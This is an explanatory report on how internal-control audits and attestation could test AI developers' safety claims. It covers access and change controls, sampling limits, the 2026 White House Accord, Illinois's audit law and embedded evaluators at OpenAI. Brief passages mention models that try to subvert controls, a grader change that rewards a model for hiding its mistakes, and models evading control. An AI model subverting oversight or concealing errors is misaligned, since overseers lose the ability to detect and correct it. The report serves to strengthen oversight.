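# Auditing AI developers' training and release controls: what internal-control audits can say about safety claims

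## What an internal-control audit is, and what an AI developer would have audited

In an internal-control audit, an independent accountant examines the processes a company uses to run its operations properly, report accurately and comply with the law. The auditor studies the company's rules (such as who may access a system, who must approve a change and which tasks must be done by different people), then picks cases from its records and checks whether people followed the rules. The auditor does not redo the company's work. Accountants have long tested financial systems this way, and companies that run software for other businesses often buy a similar audit of their security to show customers.

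Companies that build large AI models have processes of this kind too. Engineers need permission to copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, produce the model's outputs. Staff also authorise training runs, test the results and decide to release models. An audit of these processes is one possible piece of evidence about a developer's safety claims, meaning its statements about a model's risks, its safeguards or the process that produced it. How strong this evidence is remains debatable. A model's behaviour comes from training and isn't written line by line like payroll software, so a well-run process could still produce a model that behaves badly.

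### Controls, with payroll as the example

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and writes the internal-control rules those agencies follow. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) defines internal control as a process, run by an organisation's board, managers and staff, that gives reasonable assurance that the organisation will achieve its operations, reporting and compliance objectives. GAO adapted this scheme from a framework by COSO, a committee of US accounting and auditing bodies.

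"Reasonable" assurance leaves open the possibility that something will go wrong. GAO lists factors that can cause even a well-built system to fail, such as human error, biased judgement, managers who override the rules and employees who collude.

Some controls apply to a single program, as when a payroll application might reject any timesheet with more than 168 hours in a week. IT general controls apply to all or most of an organisation's computer systems. The narrower checks depend on them, since the limit on hours offers little protection if any clerk can switch it off. The three general controls that matter most for AI developers are access, change management and segregation of duties.

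Access controls determine who can open the payroll system and what they can do inside it. For example, a clerk may edit bank details, a line manager may only approve hours, and most staff can see only their own payslips. GAO expects managers to update these rights promptly when someone changes jobs or leaves. An auditor can test whether they do this without knowing much about payroll. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the usual method is to take a sample of people who have left and check the ticketing system for proof that the company revoked their access.

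Change management is the set of rules for requesting, reviewing, testing, approving and recording changes to a system. Suppose a programmer rewrites the overtime formula in a payroll system. Under GAO's rules, someone must authorise, document and test the change, and an independent reviewer must check it. Without those steps, a mistyped multiplier could cause errors in 2,000 payslips before anyone noticed.

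Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can both carry out and approve, or carry out and conceal, the same action. In a classic payroll fraud, a clerk adds an invented worker, known as a ghost employee, and gives the clerk's own bank account. If the same clerk approves the monthly payment, nobody else checks it. GAO suggests having different people design, test and implement new computer systems. Two employees can still get round this control by colluding. If a team is too small to divide the work, GAO wants managers to put another control in place, which might be a later review by someone outside the team.

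Controls also differ in whether they prevent a problem or detect it afterward. Blocking clerks from approving their own entries prevents a ghost employee, while a monthly comparison of the payroll with the personnel list detects one. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first, and notes that the value of detection depends on how quickly the problem is then corrected. A payroll department can sometimes recover a bad payment, but a developer has no comparable remedy once its model weights have reached an outsider.

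### What an attestation concludes

Customers, investors and regulators cannot inspect a company's payroll system themselves, so they rely on an attestation, which is an independent practitioner's written conclusion on whether a subject, or a statement about it, meets stated criteria. *AT Section 101*, an attestation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, the US regulator of listed companies' auditors), applies when an accountant reports on something another party is responsible for. That party, usually the company, is called the responsible party, the accountant is the practitioner, and the people who rely on the report are its users. MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants, explains that the practitioner must be independent of the responsible party and of whoever commissions the work, if that is someone else.

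CAMICO defines the subject matter as what someone measures or evaluates against a set of benchmarks, called criteria. For the payroll company, the subject matter might be its access controls in 2026, and one criterion might be that the company closes a leaver's account within one working day. Two auditors with the same records should agree on whether the company met that criterion. If the criterion were that the company "manages access responsibly", they might disagree, and their opinion would be less useful. Much of the difficulty in auditing safety claims starts with vague criteria like this one.

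Often the company first asserts that it meets the criteria, and the practitioner examines that assertion. In a direct examination, the company makes no assertion, and the practitioner measures the company against the criteria.

Practitioners offer two levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance is high, though short of certainty, and supports a positive opinion, such as "the controls operated effectively". Limited assurance takes less work and supports only a statement that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest otherwise. According to Open Exam Prep's *Attestation and Government Auditing Signals*, a study guide for accountants, an examination in American usage gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance. A limited-assurance statement calls for some care, because what an auditor notices depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked.

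The American standards for this work are being revised. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), the standard-setters published drafts in February and March 2026, partly because companies want assurance on sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity. If adopted, the new standards will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029. Audits of AI developers before then will mostly follow the existing standards.

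An auditor assesses two things about any control, which *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing listed companies' controls over financial reporting, calls design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the relevant errors when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people actually operate it that way. For example, a company may require a payroll manager to approve every new bank account. The control is badly designed if the approval screen shows only a count of new accounts. If the screen shows all the details but the manager clicks through without reading them, the control is well designed but doesn't operate effectively.

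PCAOB ranks the ways an auditor can get evidence of whether a control operates as prescribed. Asking staff is the weakest and is never enough by itself. Watching them work is better, inspecting documents is better still, and repeating the control oneself is usually best. A deviation is a tested instance in which the control did not operate as prescribed. One deviation does not necessarily make a control ineffective, since PCAOB accepts that an effective control may sometimes fail. This tolerance makes sense for payroll, where most errors are small and reversible. It is much harder to accept for a control over who can copy a model's weights, where a single failure could be enough for someone to steal them.

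The best-known attestation for technology companies is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* distinguishes three kinds of SOC report. SOC 1 covers a supplier's controls relevant to its customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 covers controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC 3 covers the same subjects for general readers. The SOC 2 criteria come from the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) of AICPA, the American accountants' professional body.

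SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report describes controls as of a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). In practice, Type 1 deals with the design of the controls. Type 2 also covers whether they operated effectively, and it includes a detailed account of the auditor's tests and their results, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes. The difference matters for AI because a developer could write a sensible release policy and pass a Type 1 examination before releasing any model under it.

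These reports are narrow. For example, the Type 2 report on the travel company ATPI (2025) covers one booking system and two of the five categories, security and availability. It deals with controls meant to give reasonable assurance that ATPI kept its service commitments and met its system requirements. It doesn't cover whether the system finds travellers good fares. An AI developer could likewise hold a clean SOC 2 report on its chat service while the described system left out the computers it uses to train its models, so the description of the system is the part to read first.

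### Certificates, agreed-upon procedures and model evaluations

Three other documents can be mistaken for attestations. One is a certificate, which states that an organisation's management system conforms to a published standard. For AI, the likely standard is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body audits the organisation before issuing the certificate, and the audit may be thorough, but outsiders normally see only a page or two with the standard, the scope and an expiry date. They do not see which tests the auditors ran or how many failed.

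In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the parties choose a list of steps together, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings. The list might include comparing forty saved models with the entries in the company's register. The report would then record that thirty-eight matched and two did not, with no opinion on whether the register is reliable. PCAOB's *AT Section 201* still requires the practitioner to be independent. Where nobody has yet agreed on criteria for a good control at an AI developer, reporting only the findings may be more honest than giving an opinion.

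A model evaluation is even less like a control audit, because it tests the model and not the company. Evaluators measure what a model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. They might send it a thousand requests for help with a cyberattack and count the refusals. The count doesn't show whether an engineer could swap the model for another one the next day. A control auditor could find that out without learning how often the model refuses. If a developer's release rule is lax, its staff can follow the rule perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

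Accountants similarly distinguish assurance over a company's governance of AI from assurance over whether the AI functions as it should. In a Journal of Accountancy article, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects engagements on functionality to be more likely at developers, while those at companies that use AI may focus on governance. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware says in the same article that "assurance" is a regulated term in many places, so her company calls its document an "evaluation report", which an AI researcher would misread as a test of a model.

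### From data to a running model

COSO, whose framework GAO adapted, has published guidance on AI for companies that use it rather than build it. In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, Emett and colleagues (2026) advise putting models, and the files that result from further training, under access control and change management like any other IT asset. In one of their examples, an accounting agent automatically posts a matched entry when its confidence passes a threshold. Any change to the threshold requires approval from several people, logged evidence and a later check of a sample of postings for accuracy. A developer has far more settings of this sort, and many take effect months before anyone can see how they affected the model.

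Auditors usually learn a process through a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from its origin to the company's final records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. An auditor of an AI developer would most naturally follow one released model.

Building a model begins with data. Staff gather text, code, images and other material from the web, licensed collections, users and the output of earlier models. They remove duplicates and unwanted content and decide how much of each source to include. Other engineers write the training code and a configuration file that sets the size of the model, the order of the data and how large a correction to make at each step. This part resembles ordinary software development, and ordinary change management fits it well.

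In pretraining, the model's weights start as essentially random numbers. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times over weeks or months. Engineers watch the run, restart it after hardware failures and sometimes change a setting halfway. Nobody reviews the individual adjustments to the weights. People can approve the data, code and settings, and then they have to examine the trained model.

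Reinforcement learning follows, often after a round of training on example answers. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, another model or a system trained on human preferences. An edit to the grader that looks trivial in the code can therefore change what the model learns to do.

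During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given point. A developer can compute a hash of a checkpoint's files, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change. By comparing hashes, an auditor can confirm that the copy testers examined is the one approved for release. Evaluators test selected checkpoints, and other teams build safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, and limits on certain accounts. Then a person or committee weighs the results against the company's policy and approves or refuses the release. Finally, engineers load the weights onto the servers that answer customers, which is called serving.

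Real projects often return to earlier steps. Developers train a model further after a poor evaluation, and they may run several branches at once. A developer working this way would normally have the records below, though their names and completeness will differ between companies.

| Stage | Records | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | File lists with hashes, filtering code, licences, proportions of each source | Whether the run used the filtered data that the developer describes |
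| Training code and settings | Version history, review approvals, configuration files | Whether someone other than the author approved each change |
| Pretraining | Job logs, error curves, notes on restarts | Whether anyone altered the authorised run partway through |
| Reinforcement learning | Versions of tasks and graders, score logs, transcripts | Who changed a grader, and who agreed to it |
| Checkpoints | Register with hashes and parent runs, storage access logs | Who copied the weights, and where a checkpoint came from |
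| Evaluation | Checkpoint identity, prompts, test settings, transcripts, discarded runs | Whether a published score belongs to the released model |
| Safeguards | Classifier versions, thresholds, test results, alerts | Whether the thresholds in use are the tested ones |
| Release approval | Decision memo, minutes, signatures, exceptions | Whether an authorised person approved before release |
| Serving | Deployment logs, hashes of loaded weights, history of standing instructions to the model | Whether customers reach the approved model |

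The hashes may not match even when everyone has followed the controls. Engineers often serve a compressed copy of the weights because it is cheaper to run, and the compressed files have different hashes from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. The auditor then needs a record of the compression and evidence that it did not change the behaviour covered by the safety claim.

Records can also omit events. GAO separates validity (every recorded event happened) from completeness (every event that happened is recorded). An auditor who picks approvals from the release log and finds the matching models has tested validity. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from the models on the servers and look for their approvals. Only the second test would find a model that someone put into service without approval.

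### How much a sample can show

A developer may make thousands of changes to its training code in a year, and an auditor will look at a few dozen. The arithmetic for what a few dozen can establish is short. Suppose that a proportion $p$ of all the changes are deviations, for instance because nobody reviewed them. One randomly chosen change is then clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ of them are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

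$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With no deviations in 25 items, the limit is 11.3%, and with none in 60, it is 4.9%. If the auditor finds one deviation in 60, the equation needs a second term for the probability of finding exactly one, $(1-p)^{60} + 60p(1-p)^{59} = 0.05$, and the limit rises to 7.7%. A limit below 1% requires a sample of at least 299 items with no deviations.

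The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being under the limit. For a developer with 2,000 changes, a sample of 60 with no unreviewed changes is still compatible with about 97 unreviewed changes overall.

The formula also assumes quite a lot:

- The list from which the auditor draws is complete. A change that bypassed the log can never enter the sample.
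- The selection is random, and the auditor fixed its size in advance instead of stopping at a convenient moment.
- The auditor recognises a deviation on seeing one. A signature from a reviewer who read nothing looks exactly like a signature from one who read everything.
- The list is long compared with the sample. For a short list the true limit is lower, and if there were only six releases in the year the auditor should simply examine all six.

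The result applies only to the period the auditor sampled. It also counts every deviation equally, whether the unreviewed change fixed a spelling mistake in a comment or rewrote a grader. A deviation rate is a reasonable measure of routine errors that recur, but it is close to useless for detecting a single harmful act. If only one of the 2,000 changes is harmful, a random sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including it.

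## Setting up the audit: who asks for it, who does it and what they may see

Before an auditor can draw a sample, someone has to commission the audit, choose the auditor and decide which records, people and models the auditor may see. For AI developers in the United States, two 2026 documents provide the broad terms. One is a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, and the other is an Illinois law whose audit requirement takes effect in 2028. Neither lists specific tests. Most of the practical terms so far come from agreements that companies have negotiated with the outsiders they give access to.

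### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). As Infosecurity Magazine reported, the companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The listed dangers are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems.
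2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

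Finance staff at listed companies would recognise this arrangement. However, the third layer covers only whether the controls operate as intended, not whether they are well designed. If a developer intends its monitoring software to scan one conversation in a thousand, an auditor could confirm that it does so without considering whether that is enough.

National Law Review points out that the Accord also has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence, methods or reports, and that companies need not publish the audit results. No agency supervises the Accord and it carries no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding".

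The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. More loosely, they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

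On this timetable, the company hires its auditor in December, a month before it settles the standards. Until then, the auditor can start learning the company's systems but can't measure them against the standards. The company might be tempted to ask the auditor to help write the standards, but the auditor would then later be judging its own work.

In the statement, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* also carried, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety". Under the Accord, the auditor instead assesses whether the company's monitoring works. Monitoring a model is itself a control, and an auditor who runs a control cannot test it independently.

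### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July with its audit duty intact. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third comprehensive state law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), after California's and New York's. New York's bill once had a similar audit duty, but negotiators removed it after heavy lobbying, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

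The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill is formally called, applies its audit duty to developers with annual revenue above \$500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each of them must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over \$1 billion in damage, because a model helped to make a weapon such as a biological one, carried out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Each developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, on these terms:

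- The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.
- The auditor receives all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking and copying.
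- The report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. It must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

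A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to \$1 million for a first violation and up to \$3 million for a later one.

The Act does not define "internal controls" beyond mentioning the appointment and authority of senior staff. One auditor might interview three executives and describe the chain of command, while another might test 60 changes to the training code, and both could call the result a detailed assessment. Because the Act sets no level of assurance, readers would have to judge from the methods section how much confidence to place in each assessment.

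"Generally accepted auditing standards" is also an odd choice of words, because in American accounting it is the established name of the rules for auditing financial statements. An accountant examining compliance with a law would ordinarily use the attestation standards instead. This is probably more a drafting problem than a practical one, since the two sets of standards have similar general requirements (be independent, plan the work, gather enough evidence, document it).

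The access terms could cause more trouble. Accountants keep working papers so that a reviewer can later reconstruct how they reached a conclusion. An auditor who may not copy or remove anything would have to leave those papers with the company. The auditor has a right of access to "materials" but no express right to interview staff or query a model. Employees also have a reason to hesitate before volunteering bad news to the auditor, because the Act protects certain employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but does not list the auditor as a protected recipient.

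### "Nonexistent infrastructure"

The trade association NetChoice, which opposed the bill, objected mainly to the lack of standards. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, its vice-president for government affairs, Bos (2026), told legislators that AI safety auditors had no recognised certification standards, licences, oversight or defined method. Bos argued that a developer would have to hire nonexistent auditors to apply nonexistent standards, or pay a fine. A second trade group, CCIA (2026), made the same argument when it asked for a veto.

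CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee on 13 May that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments the following week specified who may audit and what the audit should include, and Curran later became a co-sponsor. TechNet, another industry group, still objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards.

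NYU Stern's centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will itself create demand for auditing skills and methods. It adds that the audit is modest, because the auditor checks whether a developer kept to its own published framework and does not judge whether the model is dangerous or the safeguards are adequate. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, suggests that auditors could come from the Big Four accounting firms and from members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organisations.

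In its objection, NetChoice mixes up two kinds of standard. Standards for how an auditor should work have existed for decades, but there are no agreed criteria for a good control at an AI developer. Illinois avoids this problem by using each developer's framework as the criterion. This works only if the framework contains promises that the developer could break. NYU Stern's centre quotes a commitment that a company "may also solicit external expert input", which no company could fail to meet.

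In her testimony, Bos also objects to a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and to a vague category of child safety risk, but neither appears in the enrolled Act's definitions or duties. She is right that the Act still does not define "meaningful" human oversight.

The defenders may also be underestimating the audit's scope. It covers compliance with all of Section 10 of the Act, which includes a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer announced that a model gives no serious help to someone making a biological weapon, an auditor who took the ban seriously would have to examine the evidence behind the announcement, because approval records alone could not show whether it was misleading.

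Other governments have mostly not required an audit of this kind. In California, the sponsor's 2025 draft of SB 813 provided for independent organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and the 2025 version of AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors. In Congress, the VET AI Act, which Senator John Hickenlooper introduced in 2024, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, but has no equivalent of the annual Illinois audit.

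A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Developers may comply with the Illinois Act by following designated federal rules if those rules include equivalent audits and incident reporting. The Accord has no incident reporting and is not binding, so it would be unlikely to qualify.

### The outsiders inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, records and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access", as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These organisations study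 AI models and are not accounting firms.

Their tasks differ a good deal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Control audit or research on models? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Mostly research, with some testing of detection |
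| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training, and help to debug and align them | Research and technical help |
| METR | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and separately check whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour | The first is research, the second is close to a control test |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training are good enough | A review of evaluations |

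METR's second task comes closest to an auditor's work, because it tests whether a detective control detects anything. METR and OpenAI were still discussing the task's scope in November. Transluce's planned 2027 study of how OpenAI uses evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model would also be close to an audit of the release control. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and an accountant would hesitate to rely on Goodfire's view of a training process it had helped to improve.

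According to ITPro, OpenAI presents the assessments as supporting its commitments under the Accord. That is a fair reading of the third layer, which allows for an "evaluator" and mentions monitoring and detection. But none of the four is assigned to test who can copy the model weights or who approves changes to a training run, so OpenAI would need a different outside examiner for those controls.

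#### Access

OpenAI offers the assessors some of the resources that its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Individual agreements are narrower. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". Infobae reports that OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance on the models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because of technical difficulties, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable.

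Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They can also see selected evaluations, many transcripts from past runs and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

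Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation.

Both limits would matter for a control audit. Interviews are weak evidence that a control works, but auditors often learn from them where to look. An engineer who knows that a colleague routinely approves changes unread is unlikely to say so while the employer is listening. The Slack messages might reveal the habit, but the approval log would show only a signature.

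OpenAI responds in the same report that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi calls the four assessors credible choices and welcomes the voluntary programme, but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. The published terms seem to support that argument.

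#### Publication

The new agreements give the assessors more say over publication than METR had in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has similar terms, and it may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

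Two restrictions remain severe. First, Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models, so the public will read only about models that OpenAI has already released. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Second, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", though in accounting it would be closer to a written representation by management, which is a statement from the party under audit. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

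#### Money and other business

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR has long declined fees from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credits. Declining fees removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI still approves Transluce's embedded staff, decides its requests for access and has yet to finalise the larger assessment planned for 2027. An assessor that depends on access to do its work has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it is unpaid.

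Anthropic has turned to Accenture, which raises an ordinary concern about commercial interest. Accenture is a consulting company, not one of the accounting firms that sign audit opinions, and it already did business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two announced a multi-year partnership to sell AI services to large companies and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture would therefore be worse off if Claude's reputation suffered.

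US securities rules bar the auditor of a listed company from having a direct business relationship with it, beyond buying its products as an ordinary customer. The Illinois Act bars a "financial interest" without defining the term, so it is unclear whether a sales partnership would disqualify an auditor there.

### Does it matter who pays?

Pollution control offers unusually direct evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential already had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator.

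The trial covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors partly according to how accurate their reports were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from picking more honest firms.

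Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's results, but a plant in Gujarat could influence its auditor without such a contract because it could hire someone else the next year. An AI developer in Illinois will have the same power. The Illinois Act contains part of a remedy, perhaps unintentionally. From January 2027 the state agency will charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, and legislators could use a similar levy to fund a pool of auditors whom the agency assigns.

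There are good reasons not to expect an effect of the same size. The trial tested four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from central payment alone. There would also be far less room to assign auditors at random with a few large developers than with 473 plants, particularly when many qualified people have worked for one of those developers or hope to. And a large accounting firm may have more to lose from a public scandal than a small environmental auditor in Gujarat.

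The biggest difference from the Gujarat pollution audits is in the measurement. A technician can check a chimney reading by taking another with a second probe. Much of a control audit can be checked in the same way, because a second auditor who compares the same hashes, or the same list of former employees against the same open accounts, should get the same answer. But two competent evaluators can disagree in good faith about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, and paying them to agree with a second opinion might only teach them to give conventional answers. The Gujarat reforms therefore carry over much better to the factual parts of an audit than to judgements about a model's behaviour.

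### An accounting firm, a technical evaluator or both

An accounting firm brings a trained workforce, independence rules and a habit of documenting evidence. It is a sensible choice for a narrow claim, such as that only authorised staff can copy the weights. It doesn't need to query the model or hold the weights to test that. As a minimum it needs:

- complete lists of accounts, changes, checkpoints and releases, which it extracts from the systems itself or can reconcile with them
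- read access to the logs and approvals behind any item it selects
- interviews with staff of its own choosing, without a manager present
- permission to keep working papers, or at least to seal them on the developer's premises for a later reviewer.

But without help, such a firm could confirm that two people approved a change to a grader and still miss that the change rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes.

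A technical evaluator could notice the problem with the grader, but needs a different kind of access. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. Someone judging how training shaped a model would also need earlier checkpoints, the training tasks and the graders. Most importantly, the evaluator needs to know that the tested system is the one customers will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with great technical expertise, could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, which left outsiders with only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

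Some of this is becoming standard practice. Transluce will document its working conditions under the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, began work in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI argues credible audits depend on deep access. AVERI has also proposed four levels of assurance.

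A joint team costs more and is harder to arrange, but most safety claims worth making can't be checked without one. If a developer claims that it tested a model thoroughly and released that same model, the accountants can establish which checkpoint reached customers and who approved it, while the evaluators judge whether the tests were any good. The Illinois Act allows this, since an auditor can qualify through experience contracting with technical experts. One firm has to sign the report, and it remains responsible for deciding whether its experts are competent and independent.

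The team needs both kinds of access. It also needs permission for its members to share their findings with each other. If the developer lets the accountants see only the release log and the evaluators see only the model, nobody outside the company can check that the log refers to the model the evaluators saw.

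## Turning a safety claim into something that can be tested

Once the audit team has access, it needs a claim to test. Developers mostly write safety claims for customers and the press, and they rarely specify which copy of the model a claim covers, on what date, or what finding would make it false. Before testing, the auditor and developer revise the wording until two competent people with the same records would reach the same answer. The developer is still responsible for the claim. Under the PCAOB's attestation standard, a company must take responsibility for its assertion and can't base it solely on the auditor's work.

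### Four kinds of claim

Marlstone, an invented developer, is the example from here on. It released a model called Quarry on 1 October 2026 and made four claims about it.

| Marlstone's claim | Kind of claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people and services can read the final weights | Custody: who can reach the weights | Permission lists for every place that holds a copy, plus attempts to read the files from accounts that should fail |
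| Someone other than the author reviewed every code change in the release | Process: what staff did before release | The complete change history, with the author, approver and time of each change |
| The released model scored below the company's biological-risk threshold | Measurement: what a test found | The identity of the tested model, the test settings, all the transcripts and a dated copy of the threshold, and ideally a repeat of the test |
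| The model will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon | Behaviour: what the model will or will not do | No company record could settle it. Trials with novices and attempts to defeat the safeguards could refute it or make it more believable |

The custody, process and measurement claims could all be true while the behaviour claim is false. For example, Marlstone's test might leave out the laboratory step that novices find hardest, and Quarry might be good at explaining that step. Readers can easily miss this because companies tend to combine different kinds of claim. For instance, "We tested Quarry thoroughly and it is safe to release" combines a process claim with a behaviour claim.

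### What makes a criterion suitable

Auditors have a formal test for whether a claim is ready, which is that the criteria must be suitable. The American version is in *AT Section 101*, which AICPA wrote and PCAOB still applies. It requires four attributes:

- Objectivity: the criteria are free from bias.
- Measurability: competent people who use them ordinarily get similar results.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that would change the conclusion.
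- Relevance: they bear on the subject.

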